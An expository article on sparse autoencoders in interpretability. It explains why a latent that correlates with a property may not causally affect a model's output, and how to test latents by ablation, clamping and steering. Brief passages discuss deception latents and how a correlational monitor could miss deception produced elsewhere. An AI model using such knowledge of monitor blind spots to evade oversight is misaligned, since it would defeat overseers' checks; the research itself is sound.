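# Causal and merely correlated latents in sparse autoencoders, and training objectives that favour causal ones

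## Sparse autoencoders and the meaning of a causal latent

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few directions, drawn from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Researchers use SAEs, mostly on language models, because the dictionary's entries, called *latents*, are often easier to interpret than the model's raw activations. In one well-known dictionary, one latent is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and another on discussion of brain science. A latent is *correlated* if its value varies with some property of the input or output, whether or not it affects the output. It is *causal* if changing only its value changes the model's output. A latent can be both, but people often establish only the correlation and then describe the latent as causal.

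### Activations and superposition

A transformer language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at each position. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, used as an example in the blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), turns each token into a vector of 1,600 numbers and passes it through 48 layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in, so that x becomes x + f(x). The running total is the *residual stream*. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into one score, or *logit*, for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If each word in "The old dog slept by the warm fire" is one token, the output at "old" is a set of probabilities for the next word, and "dog" should get some share. The vectors computed along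 the way are the model's *activations*.

A common hypothesis is that the properties a model represents, its *features*, correspond to directions in the space of activations. There may be many more features than dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks represent more features than they have dimensions if each feature is rarely present, which is called *superposition*. Given five features and two dimensions, the network represented only the two most important features when features were common, and all five, arranged as a pentagon, when they were rare. Superposition causes interference, because overlapping directions make one feature look slightly present whenever its neighbour is.

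*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the smallest example of superposition, in which a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, stores two yes-or-no features. The positive part of h recovers f₁, and the positive part of −h recovers f₂. The scheme fails only when both features are present, because h is then zero and both look absent. If each feature is present independently on 5% of inputs, both are present on 0.25%.

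When a model stores features this way, its individual coordinates mix several features, and researchers introduced SAEs to recover the separate directions. Researchers now disagree about whether MLP neurons, the individual units inside a layer, are mixed like this. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, when positive and negative activations are treated separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents.

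The case for a dictionary is stronger in the residual stream, where many SAEs are applied. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, does expect something like superposition in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. One could transform them all and undo the transformation in the weights that follow without changing what the model computes, so there are no natural units to inspect.

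### The autoencoder and its loss

An SAE has two halves. For an activation x, the *encoder* computes a value for each latent j:

z_j = ReLU(e_j · x + b_j)

Here e_j is the latent's encoder vector, b_j is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The full list of values z is the sparse code. The *decoder* then rebuilds the activation by adding up the latents' decoder directions d_j, each multiplied by its latent's value:

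x̂ = b_dec + Σ_j z_j d_j

The *SAE error term*, x − x̂, is the part of the activation that the sum leaves out. The dictionary has many more latents than the activation has dimensions. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) used 46,080 latents for GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions.

The standard loss, in the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give as their baseline, is

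‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j |z_j|

The squared error term rewards good reconstruction. The second term, the L1 penalty, grows with the latent values and so pushes most latents to zero on any given token, and λ sets its weight relative to the squared error. Making z_j smaller and d_j proportionally longer would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. To prevent this, people either fix every decoder direction at length one or multiply each latent's penalty by the length of its direction. The L1 penalty also shrinks the values of latents that ought to be active, whatever the lengths of the decoder directions.

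TopK avoids this by keeping the k largest latent values on each token, setting the others to zero, and training on squared error alone. The experimenter therefore chooses the number of active latents directly. Gao and colleagues used TopK to train a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used an L1 penalty to train dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

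Both losses compare an activation with its reconstruction. Neither includes a term for the model's output, so standard training does not require a latent to affect the next-token probabilities.

About 65% of the latents in that largest dictionary were *dead*, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. An *inert* latent, by contrast, is active on ordinary text, but changing it has no measurable effect on the output under the intervention tried.

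### What a name claims

After training, a latent is identified only by a number. To name it, researchers collect the texts on which its value is highest (Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top 20) and describe what they have in common, or have a language model do so. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, call such interpretations correlational, because even an accurate description of the contexts does not establish what would change if the latent were off. It is easier to mistake such a description for an account of the latent's effect because many papers use "feature" both for what the model represents and for the entry in the dictionary. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses "feature" only for a concept the model operates on, and "latent" for the learned direction that may or may not encode it.

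Suppose that some latent is active on "old" and "warm" in the example sentence, that its top texts all highlight adjectives, and that somebody names it "adjectives". A person who uses that name may be making any of these claims:

- The latent's value is high on adjectives and low on other words.
- Changing the latent's value at "old" changes the model's probabilities for the next word.
- The probabilities change in the way that the name "adjectives" predicts.

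Top-activating texts are only partial evidence of correlation, because they leave out weaker activations and the adjectives on which the latent does not activate. Even a stronger correlation would not show that the latent is causal. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) uses a toy model whose true features are known. One type of SAE reached a recovery precision of 1.00 on this model, meaning that its decoder directions pointed at the right features. The paper still classes this result as correlational because nobody had yet intervened on the directions.

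Showing that a latent affects the output is also a weaker result than showing that it has the expected effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier steering work in which interventions on latents changed behaviour in ways that the activating contexts did not suggest. For the adjective latent, the expected effect isn't obvious from the name. At "old" the model is predicting the next word, so a latent that signals an adjective might raise the probability of nouns, or of another adjective ("old brown dog"). Unless the experimenter chooses one of these predictions before running the test, almost any change will look like confirmation.

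Shi and colleagues draw finer distinctions, between six levels of claim. These range from a feature being statistically encoded in the activations, through the model using the feature causally, to an account that predicts counterfactuals it was not fitted to. They warn that the levels do not form a chain of logical implications.

### Changing a latent

Three interventions recur in this literature. *Ablation* sets a latent to zero, or to its average value, and runs the rest of the model. *Clamping* fixes it at a chosen value c. *Steering* adds a multiple α of its decoder direction, whatever the latent's current value. All of them amount to moving the activation along d_j, and they differ in how far. Suppose the adjective latent has the value 4 at "old" and 0 at "dog":

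| Intervention | New activation | Change at "old" | Change at "dog" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ablation to zero | x − z_j d_j | −4 d_j | none |
| Clamping, c = 10 | x + (c − z_j) d_j | +6 d_j | +10 d_j |
| Steering, α = 6 | x + α d_j | +6 d_j | +6 d_j |

Ablation to the average is clamping with c set to that average. Zero-ablation can only reveal an effect where the latent is active, and it removes no more than the latent was contributing. Steering and clamping can add the latent's direction where it was never present, and at magnitudes the model never produced. A latent can therefore have a large steering effect and still do very little on ordinary text.

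"With the rest held fixed" refers to the other latents and the error term at the layer in question. Later layers run on the edited activation, and the experimenter wants to see how they respond. The formulas in the table leave the error term in place, as does *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026). Some work, such as *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025), instead edits the sparse code, decodes it, and replaces the original activation with the result. This also removes the error term, so a comparison with the untouched model mixes the effect of the edit with the effect of that removal.

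### Measuring the change

To say how far an intervention has moved the output, researchers often use the *KL divergence* between the next-token probabilities before it, P, and after it, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_t P(t) log(P(t) / Q(t))

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and the result is zero only if the two distributions agree. With a vocabulary of two words, a shift from probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to an even split gives a KL divergence of about 0.37 (using natural logarithms). Swapping P and Q gives 0.51, so KL divergence depends on their order and is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

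Researchers can apply the same measure to a whole dictionary by replacing the activation with its reconstruction and checking how much the output suffers. The choice of scale can make an SAE look better than it is. When Gao and colleagues inserted their 16-million-latent reconstruction into GPT-4, it avoided 98.2% of the increase in prediction loss that zeroing the activation would have caused. On the scale they prefer, the resulting model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Even a perfect score would not show that any particular latent matters, because it measures all of them together.

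KL divergence gives the size of a change and is silent on its content. For a guess at the content there is the *logit lens*. In its original form, nostalgebraist took activations from the middle of GPT-2, applied the unembedding as if they were final, and found that the resulting tokens often made sense as early guesses at the next word. The version for a latent applies the same step to its decoder direction:

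ℓ_j = W_U · LN(d_j)

W_U is the unembedding, written so that it turns an activation into logits, and LN is the normalization the model applies just before it. The tokens with the highest scores in ℓ_j are those the latent promotes most directly. But the calculation skips every layer between the SAE and the output, and those layers may amplify the direction, cancel it or use it for something else, so the result is a prediction that an intervention can test.

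### The read side and the write side

The encoder vector e_j determines when a latent is active, and the decoder direction d_j is what an active latent adds to the residual stream. In the usual shorthand, a latent *reads* through its encoder and *writes* through its decoder. Top-activating texts show what a latent reads, but its effect on the output depends on what it writes and on what later layers do with that. For the adjective latent, the highlighted words in those texts would be "old" and "warm", while the logit lens might list "dog", "man" and "house", and both descriptions could be right.

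Arad and colleagues found clear examples of this split in Google's Gemma 2 models. One latent in layer 8 activates strongly on the word "primary", and "primary" and its variants also top its logit-lens list. Steering with it at moderate strength did not make the model write about anything primary. At high strength, the model repeated "school" with only an occasional "primary", as if it were continuing from the word "primary". So this latent does affect the output, but mostly by indicating that the model has just read "primary", and steering with it does not promote "primary" most, as the logit-lens list would suggest. A latent in layer 22 showed the opposite pattern. Its logit-lens list contains "hair" and its variants but none of its top-activating tokens, and steering with it at a well-chosen strength produced fluent text about a girl's hair.

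Tokens don't fully describe what a latent writes, either. Liu and Deng note that a latent's output can alter the next layer's attention, the mechanism by which one position draws on earlier ones. The output can change which earlier positions a position draws on, or how strongly later positions attend to it. A latent that acts this way may have no recognisable word associated with its input or its output.

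### Finding by correlation, using by intervention

Whether a latent needs to be causal depends on its use. A monitor that flags texts about a topic can use a latent that correlates with the topic but has no effect on the model's output. A monitor meant to detect a behaviour in the model needs more than a correlation with the topic. Templeton and colleagues, who found latents for lying and deception, caution that knowing about lies is different from lying. A latent used to explain an output or to steer the model must affect the output, usually in the way its label describes.

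Researchers nevertheless commonly select latents by how their values vary with a behaviour across ordinary prompts, then use those latents for interventions. In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A correlational method had selected 39 latents for the task. Ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed that probability, while ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, even though the first edit was four times as large. Guo and colleagues chose the example after their main analyses, so it illustrates the problem but does not measure how common it is.

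## Why a latent can track a property without driving the output

Training on squared error favours directions along which activations vary a lot, whether or not later layers use those directions, so it can produce a latent that has an accurate label but no effect on the output. A separate problem arises after training, when people rank latents by their correlation with a property and use the ranking to predict the effects of interventions. Those predictions could be wrong even if every latent in the dictionary matched a feature that the model uses.

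### Squared error and variance

Suppose a model's activation has two independent coordinates. The first is 0 or 6 with equal probability, so its variance is 9. The second is 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its variance is 1. The output depends only on the second coordinate. Now suppose we train an SAE with a single latent on squared error alone.

If the decoder direction lies along the first coordinate, the latent can reproduce that coordinate exactly, the decoder's constant can supply the average of the other one, and the remaining error is 1. If the direction lies along the second coordinate, the remaining error is 9. At an angle θ from the first coordinate, the error is at least 1 + 8 sin²θ, so the first coordinate is the best direction. Training therefore produces a latent with no effect on the output. The SAE explains 90% of the variance, but a model that runs on the reconstruction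 loses the only information that affects its output. If the first coordinate is 6 exactly when the text is in French, "French text" is a perfect label for this latent.

The result also depends on a choice of scale that makes no difference to the model. Multiplying the second coordinate by 4 and dividing the weights that read it by 4 leaves the model's function unchanged. But the coordinate's variance is now 16, so the same training keeps it and drops the other one.

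A second latent would fix the toy example. Real SAEs have thousands of latents, but the number that can be active on each token is limited, and so, to a lesser extent, is the size of the dictionary. An SAE will therefore probably use some latents for variation that hardly affects the output and miss some features that do affect it. Rare features are especially at risk because they tend to contribute little variance. A feature that is present with probability p, and has the value m when present, contributes a variance of p(1 − p)m², regardless of its effect on the output. A feature with m = 10 and p = 0.001 contributes about 0.1, while one with m = 2 and p = 0.3 contributes 0.84.

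Braun and colleagues found a direction in GPT-2 small that has high variance but little effect on the output. In the residual stream before layer 10, the direction of greatest variance is almost exactly the direction of some very large activations at the first token position. At every later position, they replaced the component along this direction with its value from other text. The KL divergence from the original output was only 0.01, the lowest among the top 30 directions by variance. Their standard SAE still reproduced the component accurately, and 593 of its latents fell in a cluster of decoder directions that point partly away from it. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output and its activations in later layers had only 2 latents in that cluster, and it reproduced the component poorly at the later positions. The 593 latents may still affect the output, because each also has components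 in other directions and the experiment tested a single direction rather than individual latents.

A single direction can dominate the loss almost completely. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured the middle layers of ten language models and found between 70% and 99.9% of the variance along one direction. If an SAE reproduces that direction almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the unexplained share of the total, where w is the direction's share of the total variance. Their SAEs for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

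A direction with high variance can still be useful to the model. The very large activations behind these figures implement *attention sinks*, tokens that attract attention from other positions. Delisle and Tan cite evidence that removing the weights that generate these activations can severely damage a model. Braun and colleagues left the first position unchanged in their test.

Conversely, training can produce latents that have large effects without matching any feature. TopK does not penalise large latent values, so several latents can jointly reconstruct the dominant direction while their other components cancel out. Ablating one of them breaks the cancellation and damages the output. In five of the models that Delisle and Tan studied, on average 43 to 48 of the 50 latents with the largest ablation effects had no close match in an SAE trained from a different random seed, compared with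 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents. Adding an L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 latents with a close match from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction.

### Structure in the data and structure in the model

Braun and colleagues worry more generally that SAEs may learn the structure of the dataset instead of the structure of the network's computation. But they add that if activations were built from a small, fixed set of features, an SAE would find those features, because nothing else would reconstruct the activations as well with so few active latents. Omitting the output from the loss would then do no harm.

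They reply that real dictionaries do not settle on a fixed set of latents. As a dictionary grows, several latents with narrower meanings tend to replace a single broader one, which is called *feature splitting*. In their standard SAE for GPT-2 small, different latents are active on "by" in "led by", "stop by" and "Posted by". A large enough dictionary could have one latent for every activation in the dataset, and it would then reconstruct them all perfectly without identifying anything the model uses.

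Even when activations are built from a fixed set of features, an SAE may not recover them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features present at a time. They gave each SAE the right number of latents and the right sparsity. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of inputs instead of for each input, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. When feature frequencies varied widely, as they do in real text, TopK recovered 43% of the features and three other types of SAE recovered 7–9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

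TopK's success with equally common features shows that the directions were recoverable, at least in that setting, though 3,200 features in 100 dimensions may not be the "small" set that Braun and colleagues had in mind. The other SAEs achieved reasonably good reconstruction without finding those directions.

StefanHex, in the forum post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, illustrates the worry about datasets with a hypothetical language model whose training text excluded Wikipedia. An SAE trained on this model's activations, using text that includes Wikipedia, will probably have a latent for Wikipedia's citation syntax. The model had no opportunity to learn such a feature, so the latent describes the text. StefanHex accepts that an SAE will miss features whose concepts are absent from its training data, but objects to latents that exist only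 because a concept is common in that data.

In another of StefanHex's imagined cases, an SAE has a latent that tracks strategic deception in games of Civilization and Risk, but the model's deception comes from a feature for power dynamics. A monitor that used this latent would catch deception in those games but miss deception that the power-dynamics feature produced elsewhere.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the open Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing. A language model described each latent from its activating texts, and they scored the description by how well it predicted where the latent was active. In many settings, the scores for random and trained networks were similar, particularly in the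 larger models. When they replaced the token embeddings with fresh noise at every occurrence, the scores fell almost to chance. A good score therefore requires structure in the input, but not a trained network.

In random networks, however, the latents tended to be active on one token or a few specific tokens, while in trained networks they became less tied to single tokens in later layers. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also found little similarity between the SAE latents of trained models and those of randomised ones. So SAEs pick up something the model learned in training, but a readable label is weak evidence that any particular latent is part of it.

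The set of latents an SAE learns, called its dictionary, also depends on the random seed used in training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on one part of Meta's Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and found that different runs shared only 30% of their latents. The model was the same each time, so the dictionaries cannot all be complete lists of its features. They might be different samples from a longer list, or different ways of dividing up the same activations. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful decomposition rather than a list of the features "truly used" by the model.

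### Predicting an edit from a correlation

Now suppose that the dictionary is fine and the only question is which latents to intervene on. To compare correlations with interventions, Guo and colleagues express both as a predicted change in the output. Let H be the activation across token positions, F(H) the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the correct answer, and Δ(H) the edit that an intervention adds to the activation. The *attribution* of the intervention is

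attr(Δ) = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

The gradient ∇F(H) gives the rate at which the output changes with each coordinate of the activation, and E is an average over prompts. Suppose the adjective latent has the value 4 at "old", and the log-probability of "dog" rises by 0.05 for each unit along the latent's decoder direction. Ablating the latent moves the activation by −4 units along that direction, so the attribution on this prompt is −0.2. This is a first-order estimate, because it assumes the rate stays at 0.05 throughout the edit. One backward pass gives the gradient for a prompt, which is enough to compute every latent's attribution on that prompt.

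The competing prediction comes from a *linear probe*, a straight line fitted to the output as a function of some summary of the activation. For latent j, Guo and colleagues mostly use the score s = d_j · h, where h is the activation at the final token position. With Y as the observed output, the slope is

β = cov(s, Y) / var(s)

The *probe-implied change* is β times the average change in s that the edit causes. Because β is the correlation between s and Y multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations, this product turns the correlation into a predicted effect on Y.

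The probe-implied change and the attribution can disagree completely. Suppose the activation has two coordinates that are always equal, H = (X, X), and the output F is the second one. A probe on the first coordinate has a slope of 1, because that coordinate always equals the output. If we add 1 to the first coordinate and leave the second alone, the probe-implied change is 1. The gradient of F is (0, 1) and the edit is (1, 0), so the attribution is 0, which is also the true effect.

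More data of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. Consider the functions

F_t(a, b) = b + t(a − b)

On the observed activations, a and b are equal, so F_t gives the same output for every t. But adding 1 to the first coordinate changes F_t by t, which could be any number. We therefore can't tell from the data whether this edit would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

Guo and colleagues prove a general version. Let V be the space spanned by the differences between observed activations, and let ū be the average edit. If ū does not lie entirely in V, there is some vector ζ that is perpendicular to V but not to ū. Take any observed activation x* and define

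F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x*)

The added term is zero on every observed activation, so F_ζ and F fit the data equally well. Their attributions differ by ū · ζ, and rescaling ζ can make this difference arbitrarily large, with either sign. Correlations, rank tests, differences between class averages and probe slopes depend only on the observed activations and outputs, so they cannot determine the size or sign of such an edit's effect without further assumptions about F.

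This limit applies to learning from data alone, since a researcher who has the model's weights knows F and can compute its gradient. How often it applies also depends on the prompts. Guo and colleagues made their comparisons within groups of prompts that shared a task, an answer and a length, and no evaluation group had more than eleven prompts. Eleven points span at most ten dimensions, whereas in the models they used, the activation at a single position has 768 to 4,096 dimensions. In the median case, more than 99.9% of the length of the steering edit lay outside the observed span. With enough varied prompts, the observed differences might span the whole space, and the proof would no longer apply, though the probe could still give the wrong answer.

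### Three terms in the probe's error

Once the gradient is known, the gap between the two predictions has an exact decomposition:

probe-implied change − attribution = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

For each term, Guo and colleagues give an example in which the other two are zero. The last column of the table adds the actual effect, averaged over the possible activations.

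| Nonzero term | Activation | Output | Edit | Probe-implied change | Attribution | Actual effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stein residual | −1 or 1, equally likely | x³ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted-variable term | (X, X) | second coordinate | add 1 to the first coordinate | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit-gradient covariance | 0 or 2, equally likely | x²/4 | set to zero | −½ | −1 | −½ |

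The *Stein residual* comes from using the slope of a line fitted across prompts in place of the average local slope at those prompts. For example, the line through the points on x³ at x = −1 and x = 1 has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points. In an SAE, the two slopes can differ when the output is a nonlinear function of a latent's activation. The output may depend on whether the latent is active but not on small changes in its value, so the line between prompts with and without the latent is steep while the local slopes are close to zero. The residual vanishes if the output is linear in the activation or if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution. Sparse latents are far from Gaussian because they are zero on most tokens.

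The *omitted-variable term* arises because a probe's slope includes the contribution of everything that varies with the latent, while the edit changes only the latent. Feature splitting can cause this by spreading one concept over several latents that tend to be active together. Token positions can also cause it. For example, a latent that is active on a country's name may affect the answer because later positions attend to that name. If the latent is never active at the final position, a probe that reads only that position will predict that ablating the latent has no effect.

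The *edit-gradient covariance* is nonzero when the edit tends to be larger, or smaller, on prompts where the output is more sensitive to it. Steering adds the same amount on every prompt, so the covariance is zero. Ablation removes the latent's value, which for a rarely active latent is zero on most prompts and may be large on the few where it matters. In the table's example, ablation changes the activation by −2 where the slope is 1 and by 0 where the slope is 0. The average product of edit and slope is −1 and the product of their averages is −½, so the covariance is −½.

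In that example, the probe matches the actual effect, while the attribution is twice the actual effect because it uses only the slope at the start of the edit, which falls from 1 to 0 by the end. So attribution is a better target than a correlation for predicting an intervention only to the extent that the output is close to linear over the edit, which needs to be checked in real models.

### Tests on four language models

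Guo and colleagues ran these checks on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each. The eleven tasks included recalling capitals and birthplaces, giving antonyms, continuing a pattern from the prompt, and simple arithmetic. They selected candidate latents with FDFI, an importance score that allows for dependence between latents but, like a correlation, uses only observed activations and outputs. For the selected latents, the median ratio of steering attribution to probe coefficient was only 2.8% to 4.6%, depending on the model. Noise in the slopes alone is unlikely to explain such small ratios, because in 20,000 simulations with noise but no true gap, the median ratio was never as low as the observed one for any model.

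The Stein residual and the omitted-variable term were both large, with medians of 58–92% and 41–59% of the probe coefficient, respectively. They can have opposite signs and partly cancel, so correcting only one might not bring the probe closer to the truth.

For latents with the largest probe coefficients, the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times the measured effect of a very small steering edit, and the attribution was closer to the measured effect in all 380 cases. The attribution's advantage here means little on its own, because a correctly computed gradient has to predict the effect of a small enough edit.

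Ablations are a harder test. Among single-latent ablations that changed the output, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91–97% of cases, against 17–35% for the probe. In the "Turkish" example from the previous section, the gradient predicted a change of 0.012 in the standardised log-probability for the top-ranked latent, and the actual change was 0.015. For the 23rd-ranked latent, it predicted 0.224 and the actual change was 0.201. Overall, the predicted sizes were less reliable on the Gemma models, where the correlation between predicted and actual changes was about 0.6, compared with more than 0.9 on GPT-2 and Llama.

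The probe's score of 17–35% is below the 50% expected by chance partly because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as a wrong sign. The probe implies no change whenever a latent is inactive at the final position. On GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about 30–37% of the selected latent-task pairs had a non-negligible attribution but a probe-implied change of zero or nearly zero, almost always because the latent was inactive at that position. Probes that average over all positions mostly avoid this problem, but the attribution was still typically only 6–30% of the change they implied, and the signs disagreed in 16–54% of cases.

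The choice of prediction also affected which latents they would have selected. For 28 combinations of model and task, they used six rules to choose sets of up to ten latents, ablated each set on held-out prompts, and measured the average change in the answer's log-probability. In all 28 combinations, the sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or the probe coefficient. They also had larger effects than the sets chosen by the difference between class averages in 24 combinations, and than FDFI's sets in 23.

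The result against FDFI is the least certain. FDFI did better on Gemma-2-2B, and the overall difference could be zero after allowing for the choice of tasks. A score computed from observed data may therefore be good at finding latents with large effects, even though it cannot guarantee what those effects are. The comparison also favours the attribution rule, which picks the set with the largest total attribution and so optimises almost directly for what the test measures. Someone who wants to remove one behaviour and preserve the rest may not want the largest effect.

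When Guo and colleagues made moderately large edits, steering by a latent's maximum observed activation, the first-order estimate had the right sign in 93–98% of cases. At five times that amount, its error was more than half the size of the estimate itself for most of the latents FDFI had selected. The small groups of prompts are another weakness. In simulations with sparse latents, 95% confidence intervals for the Stein residual contained the true value only about 82–84% of the time.

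Ablating many latents at once can also make the estimate wrong, even when it is accurate for each latent separately. On the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is", ablating each of the two latents from the "Turkish" example again had close to the predicted effect. For two sets of ten latents, the individual predictions added up to increases of 0.176 and 0.316 in the standardised log-probability of "Italian", but ablating the sets lowered it by 0.142 and 0.066.

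## How to test a latent or a whole dictionary by intervention

A gradient estimate can get even the sign of a larger edit's effect wrong, so anyone who claims that a latent is causal needs to make the edit and measure the result. The edit is easy to make, but an informative test is harder to design, because a test can make an inert latent seem to have an effect or miss the effect of a causal one.

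### Designing a test of one latent

To test the adjective latent from the earlier example, we first state the predicted effect, including its direction and the smallest change that would count. We might predict that ablating the latent at adjectives will lower the total probability of nouns as the next word by at least two percentage points. Without a minimum, almost any active latent could pass, because its effect on a large enough sample is rarely exactly zero.

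The next choice is the type of edit. Ablation tests whether the model depends on the latent's contribution on ordinary text, so it suits a claim that the latent explains some behaviour. Zero is the natural replacement value for a latent that is usually off, but the average is gentler for a latent that is active on most inputs, because zero is unusual there. Clamping and steering test whether the latent can produce a behaviour, which matters more to someone who wants to control the model. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) note in *SAEBench* that steering a few latents may change the behaviour even if many others also represent the concept. Zeroing removes the concept only if the experimenter has found all the latents that represent it, so it is a stricter test of whether a set of latents is complete.

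The edit should cover the positions where the latent is active and where the model could use it to produce the output being tested. When testing how the adjective latent affects the next word, that position is "old". For a latent that is active on a country's name, it is the name, even if the answer comes much later. Editing every position avoids missing the right one but disturbs the model more. A sensible strength for the edit is a value that the latent takes on real text, such as one copied from another input. Measuring the effect at several strengths gives a *dose-response curve*, which shows whether the effect grows steadily with the latent's value.

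The experimenter must also decide whether to keep the SAE error term. Keeping it means the edit starts from the model's real activation, which is better for explaining what the model does on a given input. But the error term may contain some of the same information as the latent and so hide the latent's effect. Without it, the edit starts from the reconstruction, which suits testing the dictionary as a whole. The baseline should then be the model running on the unedited reconstruction.

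The output measure should match the predicted effect and be sensitive enough to detect it. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) used a task in which the model chooses between two names, and measured the difference between the names' logits. Unlike accuracy, this *logit difference* registers consistent effects that are too small to change the answer. The KL divergence is also worth reporting because it can reveal changes that nobody predicted.

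The next step is to compare the result with the effects of editing control latents in the same way. Good controls are active about as often as the tested latent and contribute about as much to the activation, so that the edits are similar in size. With 20 controls, a latent that is no different from them will have the largest effect of the 21 about 5% of the time. Someone who tests hundreds of latents therefore needs more controls or a stricter threshold.

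Finally, the intervention should use different inputs from those used to choose the latent. When a latent is chosen because it scored highest out of a thousand on one sample, part of its score is probably due to chance.

### A null result in a neutrino model

Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues took most of these precautions in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026). Their model, PolarBERT, processes simulated light pulses from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice, and summarises each event in a vector of 256 numbers. A small network, the direction head, predicts where the neutrino came from using only this vector. An SAE with 1,024 latents, of which 16 are active on average, reconstructs the vector. Replacing the vector with its reconstruction changes the head's prediction by 0.65° on average, while replacing it with the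 average vector changes the prediction by 56°.

They divided a million events into separate sets for training the SAE, checking its reconstructions, finding candidate latents, validating them and intervening. One latent was most active on bright, clean events, which have a lot of light and few pulses of a type that is often noise. On the validation set, its activation was higher on a random bright, clean event than on a random dim, noisy one 91% of the time, counting ties as half. The two kinds of event differ in many ways, so they repeated the comparison on events matched for the number of pulses, total charge, true direction and similar properties. Under the strictest matching, the figure was still 79%.

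For the causal test, they zeroed the latent and did the same to 20 control latents that were active about equally often. They had set three conditions in advance. The direction error on the relevant events had to rise by at least 0.05°, and both this rise and the difference between relevant and other events had to exceed the controls' average by at least two standard deviations. The error rose by 0.034°, compared with 0.024° for the controls, so the latent failed the test. Equivalent latents in three SAEs trained from other random seeds also failed. Although the label had passed every correlational check, the direction head's output barely depended on the latent.

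### How a causal latent can look inert

Ablating a latent may change nothing because another latent has the same effect. Suppose two latents, a and b, are both 1 on French text, and the output is the smaller of a + b and 1. Zeroing one latent leaves the output at 1, but zeroing both reduces it to 0. To check for this, the experimenter can ablate all the latents that respond similarly. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues zeroed a family of 194 latents that tended to be more active on cleaner events, and the direction error changed by only −0.02°. Removing equally large control sets changed the error by more than 7° on average, so the controls were not much help here, but a change of 0.02° is negligible even without them.

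The model may also get the same information from a position that the experimenter did not edit. In PolarBERT's second layer, an SAE latent tracked the depth of an event almost perfectly, but zeroing it changed the direction error by only 0.006°. The summary vector is only one position among many at that layer, and later layers can still collect depth information from the individual pulses. Experimenters can check for this problem by replacing the whole activation at the edited position with its average. If the output still doesn't change, a null result for one latent there means little.

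An intervention test can miss a real effect if the experimenter measures the wrong output. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained a second head on the same summary vectors to predict the size of the direction error. Zeroing the bright, clean latent raised the predicted error by about 36% (strictly, the 36% applies to the predicted error plus one degree), far more than the controls did. Zeroing the equivalent latents in the other three SAEs also raised the prediction. The latent and the vectors were the same in both tests, so a latent can be causal for one output and have no effect on another. In a language model, the KL divergence would reveal many such effects, but not those that appear only several tokens later.

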